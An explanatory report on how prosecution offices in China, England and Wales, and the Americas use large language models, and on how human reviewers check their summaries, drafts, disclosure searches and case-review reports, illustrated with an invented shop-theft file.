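# Large language models in prosecution offices and how people check their output

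## What prosecutors decide and what a language model does

Prosecutors bring criminal cases on behalf of the state. They receive a file from the police and decide whether to take it to court, on what charge, and often how the case ends. In the past few years, prosecution offices in China, Britain, the Americas and elsewhere have begun to use large language models (LLMs). These programs are trained on large amounts of text and produce new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They summarise files, draft documents and in some places propose a charge or a sentence. Official descriptions of these tools commonly state that a person reviews the output and makes the decision.

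### The decisions

Most prosecution services make some version of five decisions: whether to charge a suspect or drop the case, whether to seek detention before trial, which material to disclose because it could help the defence, whether to negotiate or accept a plea, and, in many countries, what sentence to recommend to the court. How much each decision affects the outcome of a case depends a good deal on the country. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026), a set of guidelines for offices in the Americas, lists charging, requests for detention and negotiated outcomes among the decisions that software may never take over.

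In China the prosecuting body is the procuratorate, which approves arrests, prosecutes crimes and supervises the police and the courts. "Arrest" there means detention pending trial, so Chinese prosecutors can approve detention that English or American prosecutors would have to ask a court for. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), its annual work report to the legislature, states that in 2025 procuratorates approved the arrest of 664,000 people and refused 326,000, or about one in three. They prosecuted 1.404 million people and declined to prosecute 347,000, or about one in five. Shan (2026) reports that 1.75 million people entered prosecution review that year and that minor offences accounted for 85.2% of the people whose cases prosecutors concluded.

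The Criminal Procedure Law, as revised by the National People's Congress (2018), gives the prosecutor one month to decide an ordinary case and usually ten days if the suspect admits guilt and qualifies for an expedited trial. In that time the prosecutor must question the suspect, hear the defence lawyer and the victim, and check the evidence, the charge and the lawfulness of the investigation. If the suspect admits guilt, the prosecutor also proposes a sentence, which the court must "generally follow" unless one of several exceptions applies or the proposal is obviously inappropriate. The Supreme People's Procuratorate reported that 84.8% of suspects admitted guilt at this stage, so in most cases the prosecutor's proposal largely determines the sentence. The legislature planned a first reading of a further amendment for 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's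 Republic of China*.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) records over 485,000 cases in the year. CPS lawyers apply a two-stage test, which the CPS sets out in *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*. At the evidential stage, they ask whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that an objective court, properly directed on the law, is more likely than not to convict. They must consider whether the evidence is admissible, reliable and credible, and whether other material could change that assessment, including material that the police hold but nobody has examined. At the public interest stage, they weigh matters such as the seriousness of the offence, the harm done, the suspect's age and maturity, and whether a prosecution would be proportionate. In *The law in action*, a lecture he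 gave as head of the CPS, Hill (2023) offered the example of an 11-year-old who steals a chocolate bar for the first time, a case in which a prosecution may be wrong even if the evidence is complete.

English prosecutors can oppose bail, but a court decides whether to grant it. They can accept a plea to a lesser charge. At sentencing, they refer the court to the relevant guidelines and do not normally ask for a particular term.

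Most American district attorneys are elected, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) treats their accountability to voters and local values as a defining feature of the office. No national code binds them. A prosecutor may generally file a charge on probable cause, a lower bar than the English one, and may also decline a provable case as a matter of policy. Judges set bail after hearing the prosecutor's request. The Constitution requires the prosecution to hand over evidence favourable to the defence, though the timing varies by state. Plea bargaining sets the American office apart in daily practice. The prosecutor can offer a lower charge or a recommended sentence in exchange for a guilty plea, and most convictions come about this way, so a trial court seldom tests the file.

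### How a model produces text, and why some of it is false

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

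After the words "the suspect left the shop without", a language model would give the token "paying" a high probability and "trousers" a very low one. Developers train the model to produce these probabilities by having it predict very large amounts of existing text and adjusting its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly. They then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of answers, which makes it more likely to give replies that people find useful.

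No step in that loop looks up facts. The model writes many true sentences because its training text contained them or because they follow from the document it was given. When it lacks a fact, it still produces a next token. A lawyer who asks for a supporting authority may get a party name, a year, a court and a page number, each plausible given the one before, for a case that no court ever decided. This is a fabricated citation, one kind of hallucination, which is the general term for false output presented as fact. In a case file, a less noticeable kind is probably more dangerous, such as a summary that changes "she stopped at the till" to "she walked past the till". Newer models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they make fewer such mistakes, but readers still can't tell from the wording which sentences are wrong.

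A model may also misstate the law because the law changes. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 retail crime factsheet* explains that the Act repeals the special treatment of shop theft worth £200 or less, so that every shop theft becomes general theft, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Passing the Act did not bring that change into force. In *Shoplifting*, a written answer of 21 May, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) said only that regulations would start it "at the appropriate time". A model trained on older text may state the old rule after it has ended, and one trained on news of the Act may state the new rule before it starts, though either answer would read well.

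Retrieval is the usual remedy. The software splits a store of documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the user's question, and puts them into the model's input with an instruction to answer from them. The answer can then include page references for a reviewer to look up. This helps a great deal with invented sources, but less with other errors. The search may miss the page that matters, or the model may misdescribe a page it was given. The search also cannot find a document that nobody has put in the store.

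An agent is an LLM connected to tools and run in a loop, where its output at each step selects the next action, such as searching the file, opening a statement, querying a database or filling in a form. A single request can then produce a finished bundle of documents. The reviewer sees the bundle, but can see the choices behind it only by reading a log, if the software keeps one. The risk of error also grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps came out right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right about 82% of the time.

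### Older tools that do something different

People often confuse LLMs with older criminal justice software, such as risk scores. A risk score estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending or missing court by combining a fixed list of inputs, such as age and previous convictions, in a formula fitted to past cases. The same inputs give the same score, and researchers can test whether about 30% of the people who scored 30% missed court. An LLM accepts whatever text it receives, and its wording can change from one run to the next. It will write a percentage if someone asks for one, but the figure may not come from a formula fitted to outcomes.

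Similar-case search is also different, because it returns existing judgments. *China*, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's survey of the situation as of August 2025, describes software for drunk-driving cases. The judge picks factors from a list, such as blood alcohol level, and sees the average sentence in matching past cases. The match may be poor and the average may hide wide variation, but the cases are real and a judge could read them. The same survey describes a system that procuratorates in Anhui province launched in April 2025, which reviews dossiers, drafts documents and detects inconsistencies. Checking that kind of output requires going back to the dossier.

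### A shop-theft file

An invented case helps show where a language model can enter a prosecutor's work. Mara Lind, aged 19, leaves an English supermarket with eight items worth £86. A security guard states that she put the goods in a rucksack and walked out without paying. The shop's video shows her at a self-checkout for about ninety seconds before she leaves. The till log records that she scanned all eight items and that the machine declined her card. In interview she says she thought the payment had gone through. She has one police caution, for taking make-up from a shop when she was 17.

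Theft requires dishonesty, so the case depends on what she believed when she left. The till log does not prove she was honest, because the screen may have clearly shown that the payment had failed. But a person has to see the log to know what the case is about.

| Stage | Text a model could write | Who should check it, and against what |
|---|---|---|
| Police report | Interview transcript, description of the video, case summary | The officer, against the recordings and statements |
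| Charge | Draft charge and reasons | The police decision-maker, against the evidence and Lind's explanation |
| CPS review | Summary of the file, list of gaps, draft application of the two-stage test | The prosecutor, against the statements, the video and the list of unused material |
| Disclosure | Description of each unused item and a view on whether it helps the defence | The police disclosure officer and then the prosecutor, against the item itself |
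| Bail and plea | Draft objection to bail, draft reply to an offered plea | The prosecutor, against Lind's record and the current evidence |
| Hearing | Opening note, legal authorities, sentencing note | The advocate, against the file, the law reports and the guidelines |
| Judgment | Summary of the evidence, draft reasons | The magistrates or judge, against what they heard |

The police, rather than the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), would probably charge Lind. The CPS's *Director's Guidance on Charging* (2020) lets the police charge any shop theft that magistrates can sentence, whatever plea they expect. They must record their assessment of the suspect's explanation and confirm that they have considered material which might have to go to the defence. A CPS lawyer then reviews the case before the first hearing, in a way "proportionate" to its facts. If the lawyer cannot yet have the video,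 an officer who has watched it must describe it in a statement, including anything that undermines the prosecution. *Condensed charging guidance published to improve police case file quality* (Jacques, 2025) reports that the CPS has since cut the guidance from 66 pages to eight.

Suppose an LLM drafts the police summary from the guard's statement alone and writes that Lind "made no attempt to pay". The officer is busy and the sentence matches the guard's statement, so it stays in. The charge repeats it. At the CPS, a second model condenses the file and gives the summary more weight than one line about a till log in the schedule of unused material. The review describes a simple theft by someone with a previous caution, and the note for the hearing draws on the review. By then several people have checked a document, but each may have compared it only with the one before it. Automation bias,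 the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, makes that shortcut more tempting.

The problem is easy to fix in this file by opening the till log and watching ninety seconds of video. Whether anyone does so depends on the time available and on whether the summary gives them a reason to look. Pizarro Zúñiga classes tools that summarise case information as high risk, alongside tools that suggest charges, because prosecutors may build their theory of the case on the summary.

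Lind's case would go through different checks in China. Goods of this value might bring only a police penalty there, though theft was still the second most common charge in 2025, with 176,958 people prosecuted. If the case reached a procuratorate, the prosecutor would have to question Lind in person and could hear about the declined card from her, whereas an English prosecutor normally works from the papers. But if Lind admitted guilt, the prosecutor could propose a sentence that a model had suggested, and the court would generally follow the proposal.

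In an American county, the first screening might start from a draft written by a language model. Pulvino and colleagues quote one company that offers to prepare "a first draft of potential charges" and to cut a day's work to an hour. Lind's lawyer might then receive an offer within days, perhaps dismissal in return for a course and a fine, and Lind might accept it before either side had seen the till log. In that case, no judge or jury would compare the guard's account with the log.

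In all three places, an office could truthfully report human review, in the sense that a person checked the output before anyone used it. That would be true whether the prosecutor watched the video and read the log or just read a clean paragraph and signed it. An office's statement that a human decides therefore doesn't show what that person read or tested.

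## Drafting, sorting and searching: when help becomes a recommendation

Prosecution offices outside China mostly describe their LLM tools as assistance. Assistance helps a prosecutor find, read or word something without proposing a decision in the case. A recommendation proposes a decision that the prosecutor or judge has to make, such as a charge, detention or a sentence. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS will use Artificial Intelligence* quotes a definition of AI used by OECD countries that lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as different outputs.

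In theory, the categories are easy to tell apart, since a letter is content and "charge with theft" is a recommendation. In practice, it is more useful to ask what would happen to the case if the reviewer accepted the output unchanged. If a suspect would face a charge, or a complaint would go no further, the output has worked as a recommendation, whatever the office calls it.

### Letters from the Crown Prosecution Service

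In 2024 more than 400 CPS staff tried Microsoft Copilot, an LLM assistant built into office software, according to Government Transformation's *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence*. They used it to summarise case notes, prepare internal documents and analyse data. The outlet calls the trial successful but gives no figures for time saved or mistakes. Summarising case notes is the use closest to a decision, because a lawyer may later rely on the summary.

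The CPS drew on the trial to build a narrower tool, which drafts letters and emails to people outside the organisation. *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, the CPS's transparency record of August 2025, describes how it works. The software takes structured case details from the CPS case management system. Fixed rules match the letter to a standard template and select the prompts, the written instructions given to the model. If the rules don't identify a template, GPT-4, an OpenAI model that the CPS reaches through Microsoft's cloud service, picks one. The model also turns legal language into plain English. The draft appears in a text editor, where the author corrects it and adds whatever the case requires. Trained staff review and approve the letter before it goes out, and the tool deletes the data once the letter is final.

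When the CPS published the record, about 30 people were using the tool and had made 230 requests, or fewer than eight each. Those requests used 424,350 input tokens and 19,850 output tokens. The average request had about 1,845 tokens of input (roughly 1,400 English words) and 86 tokens of output (about 65 words). That output is about a paragraph long, so most of each letter probably came from templates and staff.

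The CPS names hallucination as a main risk and relies on human accuracy checks to control it, backed by training, a usage policy, regular audits and management checks. It tested the tool by comparing the drafts with letters that staff had written by hand and by asking users what good content looked like. The record contains no results from these tests or audits, so an outsider can't tell how often a draft contained a mistake or how often a reviewer caught it. Deleting the data protects victims and defendants, but it also removes the best evidence of those rates, the differences between each draft and the letter sent, unless the CPS keeps drafts somewhere else.

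Little more had appeared by mid-2026. In the performance chapter of its annual report for 2025-26, the Crown Prosecution Service says it is "actively piloting AI in a number of areas" but gives no results. It reports that 82.3% of letters to victims went out on time, against a target of 87%, but this figure does not measure accuracy. Its inspectorate, HMCPSI, completed twelve inspections in the year, and none appears to have been about AI tools, judging by the list in HMCPSI's *Annual report 2025–26* (2026). HMCPSI plans to report on letters to victims in 2026-27, which may show more if the tool has spread by then. In the meantime, anyone who receives a wrong letter has to use the ordinary complaints procedure, and HMCPSI found the quality of complaint handling inconsistent and often inadequate.

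The drafting tool is assistance even if reviewers are careless, because it does not recommend whether to prosecute anyone. If reviewers approved a draft without reading it, a witness might get the wrong date for a hearing and miss it, which would be serious.

### The claim of 3.4 million hours

The Crown Prosecution Service opens the same annual report with a much larger claim, that new digital tools saved over 3.4 million hours. For its staff of a little over 8,000, that would be about 425 hours each, or roughly a quarter of a working year.

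The performance chapter gives smaller figures. A casework app, which helps prosecutors with charging decisions among other things, saved 235,000 hours in the year. A work management app, which replaced manual spreadsheets of tasks, saved 4,600. An email service handled more than 3.2 million emails, but the CPS doesn't say how many hours it saved. These three figures add up to about 3.44 million, so the headline figure seems to come from adding emails to hours. The CPS doesn't explain the headline figure, so this is an inference from the arithmetic, but no other saving in the chapter comes close to accounting for it.

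The Crown Prosecution Service had converted emails into hours a year earlier, when its *Performance analysis* for 2024-25 reported that automatically processing over 2.2 million emails had saved over 20,000 working hours, or about 33 seconds per email. At that rate, processing 3.2 million emails would save about 29,000 hours, and the three tools together would save about 269,000. That would still be a useful saving, at nearly 34 hours per member of staff, but it is only 8% of the headline figure.

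The CPS doesn't say how it measured the hours for either app. It also doesn't describe any of the three tools as an LLM, so even the smaller total is not evidence that language models save prosecutors time.

### What American offices say they do

In KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* (October 2026), Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, Utah, described how his office uses AI. He gave the example of five officers who each wear a camera on a 45-minute call and together record nearly four hours of video. The software produces searchable transcripts and directs attorneys to moments that may matter, which the attorneys then watch themselves. The office also uses AI for legal research, in closed systems because the work involves protected information, and attorneys must read and verify the sources. Gill said the office does not use AI to write motions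 or make substantive legal decisions. Its leaders have used it to rehearse difficult conversations with employees.

These limits are sensible, but they come from the head of the office and don't show how often attorneys follow them. They also cover only the moments the software finds. If the software flags 20 minutes out of 225 and an attorney carefully watches all 20, perhaps nobody in the office has seen the other 205. A wrong word in a transcript has a similar effect, because a search for the right word won't find that moment. Pizarro Zúñiga places automated transcription among the functions that do not directly influence the outcome of a case. That seems to understate its influence in an office where attorneys search the transcript instead of watching the recording.

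The district attorney's and public defender's offices in Ventura County, California, both use AI, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026). The defence's use of AI could matter a good deal, since defence lawyers have the strongest reason to look for what a prosecutor's software missed.

Some companies sell tools that go further than Gill's office says it does. Pulvino and colleagues quote a vendor that offers a "first draft of potential charges". Although it is called a draft, this is a recommendation, because it arrives before the prosecutor has decided what to charge, whereas a draft letter usually reports a decision already made. If the prosecutor accepts it unchanged, a person faces those charges. A prosecutor who receives a list of four charges will probably begin by asking which ones to remove, and the list does not prompt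 them to consider whether a lesser offence fits better or whether to charge at all.

### A summary that leaves out the till log

A summary is harder to classify because it contains no proposal. Suppose the prosecutor in the invented shop theft case receives a summary with six accurate statements: Mara Lind took eight items, put them in a rucksack, stood at a self-checkout, left without paying, told the police she thought she had paid, and has a previous caution. The summary omits the till log, which shows that her card was declined. A reviewer who checks each statement against the file will find all six correct and approve the summary.

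The line missing from the summary is the best evidence that Lind was not dishonest, and without it her explanation sounds like an excuse. The summary therefore has much the same effect as a recommendation to prosecute. It may be worse than an explicit one, because a reader who sees "charge with theft" at least knows there is a decision to make.

The better way for a reviewer to find omissions is to search the file for evidence for and against each element of the offence before reading the summary, because checking the sentences in the summary can't reveal what it left out. In Lind's case, that means searching the file for evidence about dishonesty. The search uses up some of the time the summary saved, which is presumably why a busy office would be tempted to skip it.

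Pizarro Zúñiga wants offices to configure their tools so that evidence of innocence gets the same weight as evidence of guilt. An office can put that instruction in a prompt, and it would probably help with the till log. But the model's output can't include a declined card if the police never sent the log.

### A complaint on its way to closure

Sorting tools work earlier, when a complaint first reaches the office. Pizarro Zúñiga describes how language software could help prosecutors in the Americas at this stage. It can read the facts in a police report or complaint, identify the type of crime, and predict how complex and viable the case is. It can then recommend first steps, refer the complaint to another unit, or suggest dismissal, for instance because the time limit for prosecution has passed or the facts don't amount to a crime.

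He writes that many offices in the region use AI tools without internal governance or national rules, but he doesn't name one that sorts complaints in this way. The only prosecution tool he names is Fiscal HeredIA, a search tool at Chile's Public Ministry. It extracts people, accounts, email addresses and telephone numbers from large sets of documents, links scattered information, and lets users search by meaning or by exact words. He bases his concern about sorting on how such tools work and how busy the offices are, and he gives no measured error rate from a named office.

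An invented complaint shows what could go wrong. A man reports that a former tenant stole tools from his garage many years ago. In the last line, he adds that the tenant came back last week and threatened him. The software labels the complaint an old theft, calculates that the time limit has passed, and adds it to a list of proposed closures. A staff member with 200 proposals to review confirms the closure in a few seconds.

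Pizarro Zúñiga considers early decisions like these high risk, even when they look simple. He notes that the law usually reserves them for prosecutors, but that administrative staff make many of them in practice. He doubts that "nominal human oversight" protects anyone's rights under such workloads, and he warns that closing a case without a prosecutor's real involvement could be open to legal challenge.

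A label can have the same effect without any proposal. If the software marks some complaints "low viability" and staff open those last, some may never be investigated, even though nobody recommended closing them.

Wrong closures are also harder to notice than wrong charges. A defence lawyer and perhaps a court will examine a weak case that goes forward, but nobody reviews a closed complaint unless the complainant objects. Since the office never investigated, it has no file that would reveal the mistake. A prosecutor can look for such mistakes by rereading a random sample of closed complaints in full, and most offices could probably manage a sample of 150. If 2% of closures are wrong, a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

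### Searching for material that helps the defence

Prosecutors in England and Wales must give the defence any material from the investigation that could reasonably undermine the prosecution case or assist the defence, even if they don't plan to use it at trial. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the government's response to two independent reviews, sets out the steps. Investigators record and keep relevant material. A disclosure officer prepares schedules, which list the items the prosecution does not expect to use as evidence, and points out those that may meet the disclosure test. The prosecutor reviews the material, discloses what meets the test, and continues to review whether anything else should be disclosed as the case develops.

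Parliament created this system in 1996, when a case file often fitted in a box. The average fraud case now contains more than four million documents, according to a government figure that the law firm Peters & Peters cites in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026). The burden extends beyond fraud. Computer Weekly reports an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure work and case files in cases where the CPS later decided to take no further action.

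In July 2026 the government agreed to amend the code of practice that governs this work. The new text will make clear that technology may help to identify relevant material, pick out items that may meet the disclosure test, and review large volumes of those items, and that nobody is expected to read every item in every case. The Home Office calls technology an aid and "not a substitute for legal duties or professional judgment". Peters & Peters describes the change as the first official approval for prosecutors to identify material for relevance and disclosure without any human review. Both descriptions can be right, because a prosecutor still exercises judgement on the documents that the software brings up, but only the software has assessed the rest.

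Software can use an LLM in this search to rank the documents by how close they are in meaning to a description of the issues in the case, as in retrieval. Alternatively, it can give the model one document at a time with the description and ask whether that document might help the defence. Either method can find an item that shares no words with the query. For example, a search for evidence that someone tried to pay could find a text message reading "machine wouldn't take it, whole queue staring", which a keyword search for "payment" would miss.

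The result depends heavily on the description, though. If an officer wrongly writes that Lind denies taking the goods, the software may rank the till log low, because the log has little to do with who took them. Peters & Peters similarly point out that a model's output can change meaningfully depending on how the prompt is framed.

Suppose a case has 10,000 documents, of which 50 would help the defence. The software flags 500 for a person to read, including 45 of those 50.

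| | Helpful to the defence | Not helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and read by a reviewer | 45 | 455 | 500 |
| Not flagged, and read by nobody | 5 | 9,495 | 9,500 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The software finds 45 of the 50 helpful documents, so its recall, the share of helpful documents it finds, is 90%. The reviewer reads 500 documents instead of 10,000. Even a reviewer who recognises all 45 will miss the five helpful documents among the 9,500 left unread. If the reviewer recognises only 90% of the 45, the defence receives about 40 of the 50.

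Other statistics can hide the problem. The software classified 9,540 of the 10,000 documents correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. Software that flagged nothing would score 99.5%. To find out what the defence is losing, an office needs the recall figure, and someone must first read a test set of documents in full to calculate it.

Random sampling works well for closed complaints but badly here, because the missed documents are rare. If an officer reads 500 of the unflagged documents, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about 24%. For a 95% chance, the officer would have to read about 4,300, which is nearly half of the reading saved. In a fraud case with four million documents, the same rates would leave 2,000 helpful documents unread.

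An officer reading 10,000 documents by hand gets tired and misses some too, and nobody would have read all four million. A recall of 90% may well be better than current practice, though one of the five missed documents may be the one that decides the case. A tired officer's misses are probably scattered, whereas software may miss the same sort of document, such as photographs of handwritten notes or messages in slang, in every case where the police use it.

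A defence lawyer would look for it in the schedule of unused material. The Home Office plans phased pilots of technology to help create schedules, under human oversight, and supports the aim of using AI to summarise the items on them. Like any summary, these descriptions could leave out a detail that matters. "Till data" and "till record of a declined card" could describe the same item, but only the second would make Lind's lawyer ask for it. The government will also allow schedules built from metadata, such as dates, senders and file names. Peters & Peters think these may help the defence work out what unused material exists.

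Ministers were more cautious about letting the defence test the software itself. One review proposed that an officer in Crown Court cases certify the steps taken to ensure that any advanced technology was correctly configured and competently operated. Police and other agencies raised concerns about personal certification, and the Home Office prefers to refer to organisation-wide assurance. The other review proposed letting the defence suggest search terms for unused material and see the results, subject to a judge's decision. The government accepts the principle but has not settled how it would work with AI tools.

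Peters & Peters asks, on behalf of a defence team that suspects the software missed something, "what, exactly, can they ask for, and from whom?" Lind could ask for the till log because she was standing at the till, but a defendant in a case with four million documents may have no idea that a helpful document exists.

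## Reading the case file in China's procuratorates

Chinese procuratorates are building software that reads the police file and drafts the prosecutor's report on it. The prosecutor then confirms the draft, usually by pressing a button to mark it as accepted. A careful prosecutor will also check the draft against the evidence, for example by reading the witness statement that a sentence summarises. Software can easily record the confirmation but has no good way to record the checking, so a log of 40 confirmed paragraphs looks much the same whether or not anyone read the statements behind them.

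Most public information about these systems comes from the procuratorates themselves. Their procurement documents describe what they want a supplier to build, and their announcements and newspaper articles tend to report successes. There is only a little independent evidence about errors.

### The national pilot programme

The national programme began in April 2025 with ten provincial-level procuratorates: Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Anhui, Shandong, Hubei, Guangdong, Sichuan and Guangxi. According to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Pilot program for building smart procuratorates launched* (2025), the programme focuses on 18 common types of case, such as theft, fraud, dangerous driving and drug trafficking. The list also includes rape, where the evidence is often two conflicting accounts and a good summary is much harder to write.

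The programme's first specialised working group looked at how software could help prosecutors detect violations while handling a case. Chinese prosecutors rely on police files and also supervise the police, so the pilot offices want software that summarises the police's work and finds faults in it.

The plan has a "1+N" structure, where the "1" is the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the "N" is the provincial-level procuratorates that meet the conditions to take part. They pool computing hardware, experienced prosecutors and technical staff within one national network. The provinces still develop their own systems, so a good result in one province is weak evidence of how well another province's system works.

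In March 2026 the Supreme People's Procuratorate held a video conference in Hubei with provincial and municipal procuratorates across the country. Its *SPP advances intelligent prosecution for high-quality case handling* (2026) lists three priorities from the meeting: computing power, standard electronic case files and knowledge databases. The meeting also promoted software that fills in case records automatically. Mistakes in these records can spread to other documents. In the system that Shanghai plans, for example, the software that drafts legal documents takes some details from the same records, so a wrong date or a wrong previous conviction could appear in several documents that seem to agree with each other.

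A week before the conference, the Supreme People's Procuratorate published four white papers on its criminal, civil, administrative and public-interest work. MLex's *China prosecutors embed big data, AI as digital supervision gains traction* (2026) reports that they describe data models and intelligent systems in all four areas. The Procuratorate told the legislature that Chinese prosecutors handled 3.467 million cases of all kinds in 2025, but the white papers are not evidence that LLMs were used in most of them.

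Many of the "models" in Chinese reports are programs that match databases against each other. *人智协同，赋能高质效办案* (Wang and Li, 2026), an article in the national procuratorate's newspaper, Procuratorate Daily, describes one from Hedong District in Shandong. It compares court judgments, administrative penalties and records of closed investigations to find suspects whom police in two places are investigating for the same act. More than 330 local procuratorates have used it. A prosecutor can check a match by opening two case records, which takes far less work than checking a summary of a long file.

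### From scanned pages to a review report

The most detailed public description of an LLM system for Chinese prosecutors is the Shanghai People's Procuratorate's *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求* (2026), the procurement specification for an upgrade to its language model system. The supplier has until 31 July 2027 to finish the work, so the document describes planned software, some of which may change or work less well than intended. Shanghai also has an older system, known as "206", whose functions include checking whether required evidence is present.

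An earlier project covered dangerous driving, intentional injury and theft. The upgraded system will read the files in those cases more fully and add nine types of offence: drug offences, fraud, assisting cybercrime, concealing the proceeds of crime, causing a traffic accident, damaging property, illegal business operations, prostitution-related offences, and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public order offence.

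The software starts with the electronic file that the police send. It unpacks compressed folders, looks for blurred or tilted scans, straightens the images and turns pictures of pages into text. The office's existing language model cannot do this well enough because police files contain seals and handwritten signatures. The supplier must therefore add a model that can process images, and must also process more than 20 million pages from past cases to help train the system.

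The software then sorts the documents into at least 200 types and gives each one a standard file name based on the names, dates and other details in it. Prosecutors can view the case file in the order the police sent it, in a tidier reading order, or arranged by the eight categories of evidence used in Chinese criminal cases. They can use the original order to find documents that the software has put in the wrong category.

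Next, the software extracts the people, times, places, actions and types of evidence, and connects each alleged act to the documents that support it. It also looks for contradictions, such as events that could not have happened in the stated order, stolen goods described differently in two documents, and testimony that seems unreliable. It then uses the contradictions and gaps to draft questions for the prosecutor to ask the suspect.

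During the questioning, the software would transcribe the suspect's answers, show an alert when it detected a contradiction in them, and suggest follow-up questions. In the invented shop theft case, Mara Lind would say that she thought her payment had gone through. The software might report a conflict with the security guard's statement and suggest pressing her about it, although it would be better to ask the police for the till log. This is a guess about how the feature would behave. The specification describes live alerts only for contradictions in what the suspect says.

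Finally, the software drafts all five parts of the review report, the internal document in which a prosecutor sets out the case: basic information, the police's opinion, the review of the evidence, the facts found, and the prosecutor's opinion. The software's evidence analysis also includes suggestions for handling the case, so part of the output is a recommendation, even though the office lists these tools under assistance with casework.

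The specification describes the evidence review for all twelve offences in almost the same words. The software will build a chain of evidence, summarise the documents and assess how much they prove and what problems they have. The specification includes nothing that a theft review needs and a drug review doesn't, such as particular attention to whether the suspect meant to pay. The office may add such details later, since the supplier has to agree detailed requirements with it before development starts.

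Another 22 functions check the police's conduct. One flags detainees whom the police failed to take to a detention centre within 24 hours. Another flags interview records so similar that an officer may have copied and pasted them. These functions may be the most dependable part of the system, because each applies a fairly specific rule and a prosecutor can usually check an alert by opening one or two documents. They would still miss violations that left no trace in the paperwork.

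About 30 rows in the specification, covering drug cases and forensic reports, have descriptions that don't match their functions. For instance, the row for displaying publicity videos describes a check on whether at least two people made the copies of physical evidence. Somebody probably pasted a block of text from the list of police checks into the wrong place, and the people who approved the document apparently didn't compare the two columns.

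### The review screen

A prosecutor would use the review screen to accept or change what the software has written. The Shanghai People's Procuratorate specifies the screen's behaviour in enough detail to describe it action by action.

| What the prosecutor does | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Follows the source link from a summary or a statement of what the evidence proves | Goes to the exact place in the scanned file that the text came from |
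| Opens a document from the list of cited evidence | Opens the document, at its first page if it has several |
| Adds or removes a cited document | Can analyse the new set of documents on request |
| Edits the generated text | Switches off the source link, but can generate the text again |
| Confirms the text | Marks it as confirmed, locks it, disables the button for a new analysis and changes "confirm" to "cancel" |
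| Cancels the confirmation | Unlocks the text for editing |

Several other features make checking easier. Prosecutors can display two documents side by side and search the whole file for a word. The software flags documents they have not opened. They can also open guidance on what each section of the report should examine, or select documents and ask the software questions about them.

The source links are the best feature on this screen. With them, a prosecutor who doubts a sentence could check it in a few seconds instead of possibly having to search hundreds of pages. A supervisor who later reads the report could use them too.

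Editing a sentence switches off its link to the source. This is a reasonable precaution, since the source may not support the new wording, but it makes a corrected sentence harder to trace than an unedited one. Generating the text again would presumably restore the link and discard the correction. For a busy prosecutor, the easiest way to keep a fully linked report is to change nothing. The design suggests that prosecutors might respond this way, but nobody has yet watched them use it. The supplier could avoid the problem by keeping the link and adding a label that a person had edited the text.

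Prosecutors are supposed to review the text before pressing the confirm button, but the specification doesn't require the software to check that they have. Nor does it require the software to block confirmation until the prosecutor has opened the source documents. Such a rule couldn't ensure that prosecutors read the documents, but it would stop them from confirming a report on a file that nobody had opened.

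Locking the text prevents accidental changes, and a prosecutor who has second thoughts can cancel the confirmation. But the lock also disables new analysis, so if the police send the till log after the prosecutor has confirmed the evidence section, the prosecutor has to remember to cancel the confirmation and run the analysis again. An alert that new evidence had arrived in a confirmed section would help, but the specification doesn't include one.

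A prosecutor who follows every source link can still miss contradicting evidence. If the software writes that Lind "made no attempt to pay" and links the sentence to the guard's statement, the prosecutor will find support for the sentence there, although the till log contradicts it. Source links lead to supporting evidence, so the prosecutor depends on the contradiction alerts or on reading the rest of the file to find evidence against a sentence.

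### What 90% accuracy means for a case

The Shanghai People's Procuratorate sets minimum targets for the finished system. Its answers must be 90% accurate, and it must complete 95% of the procedural tasks it starts. Each month, it must support 500 cases across 20 procuratorates and generate 1,000 documents.

The specification doesn't define what counts as an accurate answer, so a wrong postcode and a wrong account of who threw the first punch might each count as one error. It also doesn't identify who would mark the answers or which cases they would use. Before the office accepts the system, outside testers must examine the software, its security and its encryption, and users must be satisfied after a month's trial. The conditions for acceptance don't mention prosecutors separately testing its legal or factual accuracy.

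A figure of 90% describes the accuracy of single answers, but a prosecutor needs the whole case to be right. Suppose a report depends on ten answers, such as the time of the offence, the value of the goods and whether the suspect has a record. If each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The other 65% of cases would contain at least one error, which is roughly 325 cases a month out of 500. For 95% of cases to be free of errors, each answer would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

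Human review can lower these figures substantially. If prosecutors caught half of the errors, 5% of the answers would still be wrong and about 40% of cases would contain an error. If they caught 90% of the errors, just under 10% of cases would contain one. The final error rate therefore depends about as much on the prosecutors as on the model.

The 65% figure is right only if errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A badly scanned file might produce wrong answers to all ten questions, while a clean one produces no errors. At one extreme, the software gets every answer wrong in 10% of cases and none wrong in the rest. At the other, it gets exactly one answer wrong in every case. Its accuracy is 90% either way, so an office needs to know how the errors are spread across cases as well as how many there are.

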